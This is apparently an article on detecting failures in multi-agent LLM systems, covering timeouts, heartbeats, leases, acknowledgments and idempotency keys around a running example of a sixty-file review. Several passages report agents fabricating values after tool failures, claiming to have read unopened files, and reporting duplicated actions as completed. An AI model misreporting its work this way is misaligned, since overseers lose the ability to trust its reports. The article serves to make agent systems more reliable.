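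Of the 115 confirmed failures in multi-agent systems, 87 first appeared in a plan or design rather than in the engineer's code. Most of the 115 cases had an active reviewer, but it rarely flagged the flaw. The study selected cases in which the flaw had reached the final code, so these counts don't measure how often reviewers catch flaws in general. All the agents used the same small and now dated model, GPT-4o-mini, so a reviewer probably had the same blind spots as the engineer.

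### Evidence that fails to change the answer

Other agents may not act on evidence of a problem even when it reaches them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In 94.9% of the failed debates, the group did not recover from a mistake. For example, it might keep its answer despite a correction or new evidence. After an agent ignored a tool's result, the group agreed too early 70.7% of the time, about 1.4 times the usual rate.

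The groups tended to keep the answer most agents started with. When the initial majority was right, the final answer was right about 91% of the time. When the initial majority was wrong, the final answer stayed wrong in about two-thirds of debates. A correct minority failed to change the result in 13.5% of all debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

An orchestrator faces a similar choice if five subagents report "No issues found" and a sixth warns that the file tool is broken. If it goes with the majority, it ignores the warning and accepts five reports that may be false because of the same broken tool. The comparison is loose because debating agents all answer the same question, while the six subagents each have different files, so the five clean reports are not evidence against the sixth subagent's warning.

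Access to evidence helped the debating agents more than supervision did. On two sets of questions, letting them look up information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Adding a supervisor made the groups switch back and forth less but did not reduce failures overall. The agents used open-weight models, many of them small, so a stronger supervisor might do better.

An orchestrator can also detect a problem and fail to respond effectively. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of several systems, including Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of the team's progress. The ledger flags when agents repeat the same steps, which helped the system detect trouble in 41% of its failed runs, but these detections did not lead to effective responses. Across all the systems, 72 of the 95 failed runs gave the user a wrong output, and only 23 failed obviously by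 giving no answer.

### Answering while replies are missing

An orchestrator may also finish its report before all its subagents have replied. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a study of a multi-agent system for web research, recorded the status of 9,016 delegated tasks when the orchestrator gave its final answer.

| State of the task | Tasks | Share |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Completed normally | 7,849 | 87.1% |
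| Ended with an error | 634 | 7.0% |
| Still running | 498 | 5.5% |
| Never taken up by a subagent | 35 | 0.4% |

At least one task had failed or was still running in 36.3% of the questions, so missing work was much more common per question than per task. About 95% of the errors came from outside services, such as the model provider, and only 32 came from the agents themselves. Training subagents to report more honestly would therefore have prevented few of these losses.

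The failures reduced accuracy, but the published counts do not cover how often the final answers mentioned them. In web research, an orchestrator can sometimes answer correctly with one search missing because another subagent has found the same fact. In the sixty-file review, each subagent has different files, so a missing reply leaves ten files without a result. An orchestrator that stops early in such a case should report the gap, even if it has good reason not to wait.

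An orchestrator may be more likely to report a subagent's failure if it receives an explicit error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed. Depending on the prompt, they made up a value, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly indicated the failure, and agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

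An orchestrator often receives a subagent's reply as a tool result. If the same pattern holds, C's crash is more likely to appear in the aggregate report when the software returns "Subagent C failed; no files reviewed" than when it returns nothing. But an explicit error only helps with failures the software detects. If a subagent stops after four files and answers "No issues found", the software would mark the reply as a success, and the orchestrator could still believe it. The 21 runs in which Opus 5 had a warning and still accepted the false account also suggest that orchestrators may give less weight to a warning in a subagent's prose than to a tool error.

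## How can an orchestrator tell a failed subagent from a slow one?

C crashed and F finished its review, but the orchestrator received nothing from either. A subagent still reading its ninth file would also have sent nothing. The orchestrator needs to tell these cases apart because it should replace a crashed subagent, look for the lost reply of one that finished, and wait for a slow one. A failure detector identifies components that appear to have failed, though it can be mistaken.

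### Why no time limit is certain

An orchestrator can't reliably tell a failed subagent from a slow one by using a time limit if delays have no upper bound. Suppose it gives up on a subagent after 30 minutes. In one run the subagent has crashed, and in another it is healthy and will reply in the 31st minute. At minute 30 the orchestrator has received the same messages in both runs, so any rule it follows gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. A longer limit has the same problem, because a reply can always arrive just after it.

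In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) studied a model in which a process cannot tell whether another has died or is only slow. Processes can run at any speed, messages always arrive but can take any length of time, and there are no synchronized clocks, which rules out timeouts. They proved that if even one process might die without warning, no protocol can guarantee that the others will ever reach consensus, meaning agreement on one value, such as whether to save or discard a database transaction.

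The proof shows that some starting state leaves both outcomes possible. From any undecided state, the system can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be undecided. Repeating this step produces a run that never ends in a decision, although every message arrives and no process dies. The mere possibility of a death prevents the protocol from guaranteeing a decision, because it can never safely wait for any particular process.

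The theorem shows that an endless run is possible, not that it is likely. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out solutions in practice, but shows the need for more realistic assumptions about timing. The theorem also doesn't directly cover an orchestrator waiting for six reviews, because the orchestrator doesn't have to agree with anyone. But the assumption that a dead process and a very slow one look the same from outside still applies.

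Real orchestrators often have more information than that. If a subagent runs as a process on the same machine, the operating system can notify the program that started it when the subagent crashes. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts this signal with the less clear failures of agents. The orchestrator could then confirm C's crash within moments. The uncertainty remains when the subagent runs on another machine or is waiting for a remote model.

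The program around a subagent can also limit how long it runs. If it allows 40 turns and cuts off each model call after five minutes and each round of tool calls after another five, no run can last longer than 400 minutes. A timeout slightly longer than that won't mistake a slow subagent for a failed one, as long as the program enforces its limits and delivers replies promptly, but the orchestrator could wait nearly seven hours to detect that a review of ten files had failed.

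### Completeness and accuracy

Since a detector will make mistakes, it helps to specify which ones are acceptable. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) does this with two properties. Completeness concerns suspecting processes that have crashed, and accuracy concerns not suspecting those that are working.

| Property | Meaning |
| :- | :- |
| Strong completeness | Every working process eventually suspects every crashed process for good |
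| Weak completeness | For each crashed process, at least one working process eventually suspects it for good |
| Strong accuracy | Nobody suspects a process before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is at least one working process that nobody ever suspects |
| Eventual strong accuracy | From some point on, nobody suspects any working process |
| Eventual weak accuracy | From some point on, there is at least one working process that nobody suspects |

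It is easy to achieve either property alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every subagent or accurate by suspecting none. The orchestrator in the sixty-file case was accurate only because it suspected no subagents, including C, which had crashed. When a single orchestrator does all the monitoring, strong and weak completeness are equivalent.

Strong accuracy is rarely achievable, so Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that adjusts its timeouts after mistakes. Every process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If the message is late, the recipient suspects that the sender has failed. If the message then arrives, the recipient withdraws its suspicion and allows that sender more time in future. The mistakes eventually stop if delays have an upper limit, even if the limit is unknown and holds only after some unknown time, because the timeout grows to exceed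 it. An orchestrator benefits less from this method if it starts each subagent for one job and receives one reply. It has to apply the longer timeout to later subagents, or receive messages during the job.

Chandra and Toueg also proved that processes can reach consensus using a failure detector that has only weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy, provided that more than half of the processes keep working. Such a detector can keep making mistakes about some processes forever. These mistakes can delay a decision but cannot produce a wrong one, because the protocol does not assume that a suspected process has actually crashed. An earlier system called Isis forced any suspected process to crash, so every suspicion became true. Isis needed long timeouts because each false alarm killed a working process.

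An orchestrator that terminates a late subagent can correctly report that the subagent has stopped, but it may lose the work. It can instead treat lateness as a possible sign of failure and write "No reply from subagent F after 30 minutes". That statement is true whether F is dead, slow or finished, and the orchestrator can still use F's review if it arrives.

### What a time limit costs

The cost of a time limit depends on how much completion times vary. As an illustration, suppose that working subagents take a median of 10 minutes and that their times follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1. This means that the natural logarithm of the time has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the subagents finish within 10 minutes, but a few take much longer. The share still working after t minutes is

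1 − N(ln(t / 10)),

where N(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At 30 minutes, ln 3 is about 1.10, so 13.6% of working subagents have not yet finished and the orchestrator would wrongly condemn them.

The next table applies this to a team of 20 subagents. The third and fourth columns assume that all 20 are working and that their times are independent. The last column assumes instead that 5% of subagents crash before replying.

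| Time limit | Working subagents condemned | Average number out of 20 | Chance of condemning at least one | Share of silent subagents that really crashed |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 30 minutes | 13.6% | 2.7 | 95% | 28% |
| 60 minutes | 3.7% | 0.7 | 53% | 59% |
| 120 minutes | 0.6% | 0.1 | 12% | 89% |
| 164 minutes | 0.3% | 0.05 | 5% | 95% |

With a time limit of three times the median and 20 healthy subagents, the orchestrator would almost always give up on at least one. To have a 95% chance of giving up on none, it must wait 164 minutes, more than 16 times the median.

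If the orchestrator replaced every silent subagent at 30 minutes, 72% of those it replaced would still be working, and the replacements would duplicate their work. Half of the subagents still working at 30 minutes would finish within another 14 minutes. At 60 minutes, the median remaining time for those still working rises to 21 minutes, because in this distribution subagents that have run longer tend to have more time left.

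Subagents that share a model provider often slow down together. If each subagent's distribution of completion times stayed the same, an average of 2.7 per run would still be wrongly declared failed, but these false alarms would cluster, with none in many runs and a dozen in others.

### Heartbeats and leases

Heartbeats, which are short messages a component sends at regular intervals to show it is running, make it possible to distinguish a failed subagent from a slow one sooner. A hard review can take ten times as long as an easy one, but the program around the subagent can send a heartbeat every ten seconds during both.

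*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for such messages. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 seconds, and a status server marks the agent "unreachable" if nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of language-model agents that run a smart home, similarly marks an agent as unresponsive after two missed intervals.

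Heartbeats alone would not distinguish C from F, because F's process also stops when its work is done. The orchestrator needs another message to tell them apart. In the proposed protocol, an agent reports each task as completed or failed, and deregisters when it shuts down cleanly. If these messages took a different route from F's reply, the orchestrator could learn that F had finished and that only its review was missing. For agents created for a single job, Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a longer-lived program, such as the one running the orchestrator, report on their behalf.

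If F's completion message is also lost, F looks like C again. The same ambiguity affects individual tool calls. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests for a network timeout that occurs after a server has begun or completed the requested action.

With leases, an orchestrator has less need to know whether a subagent is alive. A lease is a permission to act that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. Once it expires, the orchestrator can assign the task to another subagent, because the first is no longer allowed to act even if it is still running. When an agent in HearthNet fails, the root agent checks a log to see which subtasks are confirmed and reissues unfinished ones only under a new lease. It rejects any command that arrives under an expired lease.

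Leases protect a system only if some component checks them before an action takes effect. They are most useful when a slow subagent and its replacement might edit the same file or operate the same device. There is less reason to refuse late work in a code review, since F's report on ten files is as informative after an hour as after ten minutes.

### A suspicion level instead of a verdict

An orchestrator might reasonably start a replacement on weak evidence but want much stronger evidence before deleting a subagent's working files. One yes-or-no timeout cannot serve both purposes. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, designed a detector that outputs a suspicion level, φ (phi), which rises as the silence continues. It stores the intervals between recent heartbeats, fits a normal distribution to them and calculates

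φ = −log₁₀ P,

where P is the probability that a heartbeat arrives later than the time already waited. If the fitted distribution is right, a live process is silent long enough for φ to reach 1 in about 10% of intervals, 2 in 1% and 3 in 0.1%.

Suppose heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Then φ reaches 1 after 12.6 seconds, 2 after 14.7 and 3 after 16.2. With the lognormal completion times from the earlier example, the same formula puts φ at those values after 36, 102 and 220 minutes.

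Hayashibara and colleagues describe a coordinator that uses three thresholds. At the lowest, it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker. At the next, it reassigns the worker's unfinished jobs, and at the highest, it removes the worker and frees its resources. An orchestrator could use the same steps for its subagents.

φ measures how unusual the silence would be for a live process, not the probability that the process has crashed. In the earlier example, only 13.6% of working subagents were silent at 30 minutes, but they made up 72% of all silent subagents because crashes were rare.

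The probabilities also depend on the assumed distribution. Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector for a week on nearly six million heartbeats sent from Switzerland to Japan. By the formula, a live process should reach a φ of 8 once in 100 million intervals. In the test, single lost heartbeats caused false suspicions at thresholds up to somewhere between 8 and 12. The longest run of losses was 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes.

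Overall, the detector performed about as well as a leading earlier design, so its main advantage is flexibility, which not everyone needs. In a 2013 discussion titled *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, developers of Akka, a toolkit for distributed programs, observed that using φ mostly meant tuning one setting, the longest acceptable pause between heartbeats.

### Running without making progress

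A heartbeat proves that a process is running, but its work may still be stalled. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, describe an incident in ZooKeeper, a program that helps other distributed systems coordinate. In this gray failure, users' attempts to write data timed out for more than ten minutes while ZooKeeper answered the health check "RUOK" with "IMOK".

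Lou and colleagues studied 100 partial failures in five mature systems. The causes varied widely and took effect only in real use, so engineers would struggle to write a check for each by hand. Their tool, OmegaGen, analyzes a program's code and generates watchdogs that exercise the operations the program depends on, such as writing to disk, and raise an alarm if those operations fail or hang. The watchdogs exposed a previously unknown bug in the latest version of ZooKeeper.

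A simple watchdog program would have caught E's broken file tool by using it to open a file with known contents before E started and every few minutes afterwards. An empty result would show that the tool was broken. The check must run with the same permissions as E. The backups in Wu's assistant failed because a rule blocked scheduled programs, so a check run by hand might have passed. D would pass this check because its tool worked.

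Progress counters help detect a subagent that is alive but stuck. In the protocol that Gosmar and colleagues propose, the agent should send its heartbeats from its main work loop, because a separate thread could keep sending them while the loop is blocked. Each heartbeat can include a counter that increases when the agent completes a step, such as a model call. If the counter stops for a set time while the agent is supposed to be working, the server marks the agent "stalled". Tasks waiting for human approval or another agent's result don't count as stalled.

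However, the counter would keep rising if a subagent opened the same file fifty times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing each action and its result with recent ones to catch repetition, and tracking a task-specific measure, such as the number of passing tests. For a file review, a suitable measure is the number of different files opened, which a program can count from the tool calls.

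Asking the model how far it has got is less reliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents end each message with one of four labels for the stage of the task, then compared the labels with the actual state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled at least 87% of messages correctly before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% in the middle of the task. Most of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed.

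GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. After the researchers removed formatting that their strict parser rejected, its labels were correct 100% of the time mid-task but only 48% of the time after completion. A stall detector that relied on such labels would wrongly flag some models as stalled while they were working and others after they had finished.

### Restarts that hide failures

Once a detector suspects that a subagent has failed, software can restart it automatically. Much of the practical experience with automatic restarts comes from Erlang, a programming language that Joe Armstrong helped create. In *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003) pointed out that duplicating a component protects against broken hardware but not faulty software, because the copy contains the same fault.

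Erlang programs separate the workers that do a job from the supervisors that watch and restart them. The supervisors form a tree, in which higher supervisors watch lower ones. If a supervisor's workers crash more than a set number of times within a set period, it stops them, shuts itself down and leaves the problem to the supervisor above.

Restarting works well for temporary faults, such as a brief network outage. It does not help if one of the ten files crashes every subagent that opens it, and the restarts may conceal the problem. If half of all attempts at a job crash and the supervisor allows up to five attempts, about 97% of jobs eventually succeed, so a report that counts only finished jobs gives little sign of the crashes.

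The restart limit alerts the next level to repeated failure, but some systems for language-model agents have no such limit. *Wactorz* (2026), in which a model writes the code of new agents, restarts a crashing agent indefinitely, with pauses that grow to as long as an hour. Its designers reason that most outages end, and that a retired agent would stay down until someone noticed. That is sensible for an agent that depends on an unreliable sensor, but an agent with a permanent fault could crash every hour for months, so the number of restarts needs to reach someone who can act on it. Wactorz doesn't restart agents whose code fails to compile, and reports them to the user instead.

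Armstrong's thesis also advises that a program that cannot do its task should try a simpler one. *Joe Armstrong's Thesis* (2009), a programmer's blog post, objects that many business tasks have no simpler version, since a system either places a financial order or does not. A file review usually does have one, which is to list the files that nobody managed to review.

### Tests on language-model agents

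Several 2026 projects apply these ideas to language-model agents, but there is little evidence of how well timeouts and heartbeats work for such agents. Gosmar and colleagues present their protocol as a draft for discussion, and HearthNet's handling of expired leases is part of a demonstration. The vocabulary is also unsettled. In *CORAL* (2026), a system of agents that search for new solutions to open-ended problems, a "heartbeat" is a scheduled prompt that interrupts an agent with an instruction to reflect, not a sign that the agent is alive.

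*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the closest test. A check for whether a run had completed caught all seven runs that had stopped silently, while statistical monitors of the agents' steps caught only one of three fabrications. Both samples are small, and a check that catches only two-thirds of silent stops would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

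*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for agents that keep responding while the quality of their work drops. Other agents score each piece of work. If an agent's scores stay low, the system isolates it until test tasks show that it has recovered. While some agents were degraded, the system answered 83.9% of questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative. The paper degrades agents by switching them to a weaker model and leaves other kinds of failure to future work. The experiment therefore shows that peers can detect lasting poor quality, but not whether they can tell a failed subagent from a slow one.

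*Towards an Agent Operating System* argues that classical detectors don't fit agents because they assume a component is either healthy or crashed. The argument holds for D and E, which replied and would have passed any timeout. It is weaker for C, since the process that runs a subagent can crash like any other.

No published figure seems to exist for how often a given timeout marks working subagents as failed. Operators can estimate it from their own logs by counting how many successful runs lasted longer than the proposed limit. They also need to account for runs that an earlier timeout cut off, because otherwise the longest runs will be missing from the data and the new limit will look safer than it is.

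## What must be acknowledged when work is delegated?

When C and F don't respond, a timeout gives the orchestrator reason to suspect trouble, but it doesn't identify the step that failed. Acknowledgments, messages confirming that a specific step has happened, can narrow this down. But they can get lost like any other message, so no number of them can remove all uncertainty.

### The Two Generals problem

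Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use this well-known puzzle to explain why the generals can never agree to attack, even if every message gets through.

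General A sends a messenger to General B proposing an attack at dawn. A won't attack without confirmation that B received the proposal, so B sends the messenger back. B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it, so B needs A to confirm receiving it. Each message that arrives resolves the receiver's doubt but leaves the sender unsure whether it got through.

A longer exchange doesn't help. Suppose some plans did work, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends its last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message never comes. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a plan with fewer messages would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needed the fewest. A plan with no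 messages fails because B never hears about the attack. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

Practical protocols rely on weaker forms of agreement. Halpern and Moses describe some that real systems can often reach, such as a guarantee that both sides will act eventually, or within a fixed time of each other. An orchestrator needs even less, because it doesn't have to act at the same moment as F. It only needs to receive F's review, and F can safely remain unsure whether the review arrived. The software around F can keep sending the review until it gets an acknowledgment. If the acknowledgment is lost, the orchestrator receives a second copy of the review and discards it.

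If the channel loses one message in ten and each loss is independent, five attempts will all fail only once in 100,000 cases. Resending doesn't help if the channel is completely broken, as in the OpenClaw bug, where the relay could not work between separate processes. F's review should therefore also be stored where the orchestrator can look for it.

### Delivery does not prove completion

The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) reports that this notice was never very helpful to applications. The sending application needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and only the program at the other end could confirm that.

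Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. A's disk may return wrong data, a program on either machine may garble the file while copying it in memory, the network may lose part of it, or either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats. They instead have B read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), and send that to A. The transfer counts as complete only if the number matches the checksum of the original, so this one comparison covers every step in between.

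The end-to-end argument is that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the ends of a communication system, so the system cannot supply them alone. A network at MIT checked data on each link between gateway computers, and programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. But one gateway was swapping pairs of bytes while copying data inside its own memory, about once in every million bytes. These errors corrupted some of an operating system's source files, whose owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

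Reliability at lower levels still saves time. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file sent as 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time, so resending the lost messages is faster than resending the whole file. Similarly, reliable delivery of subagents' replies saves the orchestrator from repeating reviews, but it doesn't show that the subagents did the reviews properly.

Even "I did it" is weaker evidence from a subagent than from a file-transfer program. Agents in OverclaimBench often claimed to have read files they had never opened. In the file transfer, computer A compares checksums instead of relying on B's report. A list of opened files taken from F's trace would be closer to a checksum than F's own report is.

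### Six steps to confirm

Agent systems often use one word, such as "done" or "delivered", for several steps between a request and the final report. Each step needs its own confirmation because a failure can occur after any of them.

| Acknowledgment | Loss it can expose | What it cannot show |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Task received | The request never reached the subagent | That the subagent will do the work |
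| Task accepted, scope restated | The subagent refused, or a file or condition dropped out of the request | That the subagent will keep to the scope |
| Work started | The system opened a session but no work began | That the work is still going on |
| Work finished | The subagent crashed or stopped early without reporting | That the work is complete or correct |
| Result received by the orchestrator | A finished result went missing on the way | That the orchestrator took it into account |
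| Result used in the report | The orchestrator left out a result or a failure notice | That the report describes it correctly |

Ordinary conversation can blur the difference between receiving a task and accepting it. A subagent that replies "Sure, I'll take a look" hasn't committed to looking at ten particular files. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system for managing deployed agents that separates the two. Agents can ask each other questions and get answers, but they commission work through a separate path, and the system gives accepted work a stable identifier and an assignment.

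If the receiving agent restates the scope of its task, the orchestrator can catch a condition that the request has lost. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how such conditions weaken when agents hand work over. In its set-up, one agent reads the full policy, which might forbid sharing a resource without approval, and a second agent acts on only a handoff note. If the note leaves out the approval requirement, the second agent has no way to notice. The orchestrator could notice if the second agent repeated its instructions back before acting. But if the orchestrator left out a file when it divided the work, the restatement will match the faulty request and won't reveal the omission.

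OpenClaw returns a run identifier as soon as an orchestrator requests a subagent, which confirms that the request was registered but not that work has begun. A record that a run started is also weak evidence that it is still active. Unless OpenClaw can verify that a process still owns an unfinished run, it stops counting the run as active after two hours, or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. OpenClaw treats delivery as complete once the orchestrator has taken over the result, even if the orchestrator then decides to tell the user nothing, so a correct delivery record doesn't show that the user was told about the result.

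The six acknowledgments don't always require six messages. A result with the right task number shows that the subagent received the task, so for a two-minute job the result can replace the first four acknowledgments. Separate messages are worth sending when a job runs for hours.

### How many times did the work run?

Once an orchestrator has waited long enough for a reply, it has to decide whether to repeat the request. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) deals with the same decision in a system that let a program on one computer run a procedure on another as if it were local. The system guaranteed that if the call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the caller got an error instead, the procedure had run once or not at all, and the caller was not told which.

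This rule is called "at most once". The table compares it with two others, using definitions from University of Washington course slides. In the last two columns, F has either ten files to review or ten suppliers to pay.

| Rule | If a reply arrives | If the call fails | Ten files | Ten payments |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| At least once | The work ran one or more times | It may have run, perhaps several times | Safe, with some repeated reading | Some suppliers may get paid twice |
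| At most once | The work ran once | It ran once or not at all | Some files may stay unread | Some suppliers may stay unpaid |
| "Exactly once" | The work ran once | The caller keeps trying | Each file counts once | Each supplier gets one payment |

No protocol can guarantee that a request arrives exactly once over a channel that loses messages. Systems that offer "exactly once" delivery resend the request as often as necessary and make sure that the extra copies have no effect. If the receiver never recovers, the caller may wait forever.

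Birrell and Nelson used call identifiers to detect duplicate calls. Each identifier names the calling machine and process and includes a sequence number. The receiver remembers the last number from each process and discards any call whose number is not higher. The result acknowledges the call, and the next call acknowledges the result, so a quick call needs only two packets.

Sequence numbers that only have to increase can't reveal a lost call, because they may skip values. The numbers must be consecutive for a gap to indicate a problem. If the orchestrator receives an agent's progress messages 1, 2 and 4, then message 3 is missing or late. A missing last message leaves no gap, so the orchestrator also needs the total, such as "task 6 of 6".

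An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) describes a system that runs calls at least once, so procedures should return the same result every time. Repeating a code review is harmless but not strictly idempotent, because the second review may find a defect that the first one missed. The orchestrator must still recognize both reviews as task 6, or it could count F's ten files twice.

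Suppose instead that F has to pay ten suppliers and crashes after paying four. A replacement that starts from the beginning will pay those four again, and if the orchestrator decides not to retry, the other six will get nothing. An idempotency key solves this problem. The client attaches this identifier to a request, and the payment service carries out at most one request per key. When the replacement sends all ten payments with the original keys, the service returns the earlier outcome for the first four and makes the other six.

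*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content and a rounded time. A replacement subagent would have a different identifier and therefore a different key, so the service would pay again. With a key computed from the content alone, the service would treat two genuine $50 payments to the same supplier as one. An invoice number works better, provided the orchestrator sets it before F starts and gives the same one to any replacement.

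### What agents do after a lost reply

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action that has already happened. Nine recent models worked on tasks such as billing customers and announcing releases, using six simulated services that sometimes failed. Across 25,930 runs, a program compared each agent's actions with a record of what the services had done.

When a service had carried out a request but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They checked first and saw that the charge or post already existed. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs.

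The same strong models did much worse when the request was still on its way when they checked. In 56% of runs, they found nothing and sent the request again, and the service carried out both. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. A request that will never run and one that will run in an hour look the same until the hour is up. An agent that reliably finishes the job when the first request never runs must send it again, so it will create a duplicate when the first request is only delayed. Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs and took an average of 50 simulated minutes. Automatically attaching idempotency keys raised this to 94% and took a minute and a half.

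Keys prevented most duplicates even when agents had to attach them without help from other software. Once every service accepted a key, agents supplied one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

Other precautions backfired. When the software around the model silently retried failed requests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The strong models also produced duplicates less often on a service with no way to check (13%) than on services with one (28–31%), because agents that couldn't check usually asked a human operator.

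Most duplicates would also have been silent failures, because an orchestrator would have received an ordinary success message. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it listed no action as uncertain.

The services and delays were simulated. The tests of universal keys are exploratory because Li added them after registering the original plan. Each task also told the agent to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on failures that a check could have resolved, mostly among the weaker models.

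### Actions that nobody listed in advance

Programmers normally attach a key to each operation that must not happen twice, but this is harder when agents choose their operations while they run. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 recorded incidents on such a platform, where agents write, test and repair software. The platform's programmers could not list the agents' operations beforehand. They had listed the platform's own recovery actions, and the platform did prevent duplicates of those.

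A retry can damage later work. In one incident, a component wrote events to a log, and a test required exactly one event. The platform cleaned up the agent's workspace between attempts, but the log was outside it, so 21 events accumulated over four hours and six invocations. The test failed because it counted events from earlier attempts. The component was correct, so no change to its code could have made the test pass.

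Shaikh and colleagues propose a ledger of the effects each delegated task has already had, to be checked before any retry. They have not built it. Li's results suggest a partial alternative, since agents can attach keys to actions that no programmer foresaw, if the service accepts the keys. But the platform's agents installed packages and wrote to databases without any such protection. A replacement subagent would also need its predecessor's keys, and a crash would erase them if they existed only in the predecessor's context window.

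They also want a system to return different results for different kinds of refusal. If it blocks an action because the action has already happened, it should return "suppressed as duplicate". If it stops an agent for making no progress, it should return a different result. Their platform treats both as the same fatal outcome, so an orchestrator could report completed work as missing.

Stricter checks can also block correct work, as the platform's own safeguards did in twelve incidents. In the most wasteful one, an agent spent 107 turns without an accepted edit because a rule based on a wrong diagnosis kept it from even reading the file that contained the defect.

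The incidents come from one platform, and the team that built it also diagnosed them. In many cases, the team confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and watching the failure return. That is good evidence of what went wrong in those cases, but without a controlled comparison, the study can't show how much the proposed remedies help.

### Contracts for delegated work

D's original instructions didn't require it to report unread files. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) would put such duties into a delegation contract that travels with the task. The contract extends the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), a format for messages between agents. It states the objective, success criteria, a budget, a deadline and what should happen if the result breaks the terms. In one example, an agent must extract revenue figures within 5,000 tokens by 18:00 and "fail explicitly if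 unavailable."

This duty to fail openly differs from the similarly named "fail_open" setting, under which the orchestrator's software accepts a result that breaks the contract and logs the violation. Under "fail_closed", the software rejects the result and returns an error, with the rejected work attached as partial output. An orchestrator that needs to detect failures should generally use "fail_closed", because under "fail_open" the violation may stay in a log that nobody reads.

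Prakash also replaces free-text error messages with fixed categories, each marked as worth retrying or not. A crash like C's would be a runtime error, which the protocol marks as worth retrying. Retrying is safe when reading files, but Li's results show that it isn't safe for payments without keys. The retry mark should therefore depend on the action as well as the error.

If D had ignored its duty, the contract would not have revealed it, because the software checks only the budget and the deadline. Success criteria are free text that no program verifies, and agents can misreport the tokens they use. An agent that doesn't support contracts processes the task as usual. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests adding verification standards to the task records of A2A, another protocol for communication between agents.

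Nobody has yet tested whether LDP's contracts reduce silent failures. Prakash's experiments are about choosing an agent. In a simulation, three of ten agents exaggerated their quality, and picking the agent with the highest claimed score gave worse results (0.55) than picking at random (0.68). The effect appeared in only 10 of 36 variations, and the test with real models used just ten tasks.

### Bringing C and F to a correct outcome

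A program running the sixty-file review could combine these methods as follows.

1. The program writes six numbered tasks to storage that will survive a crash. Each entry names its ten files. C gets task 3 and F gets task 6.
2. It sends out each task with its number, a deadline and a duty to return a verdict on every file or name the files that the subagent could not read.
3. Each subagent accepts by repeating its task number and file names, which the program compares with its own list. If no acceptance arrives, the program sends the same task again under the same number.
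4. C opens its first file, and the software around it reports that work has started. C then crashes.
5. F finishes. The software around F saves the review under task 6 and sends it, but the message gets lost. Since no acknowledgment comes back, the software sends the review again. If every attempt fails, the program will still find the saved copy when the deadline passes.
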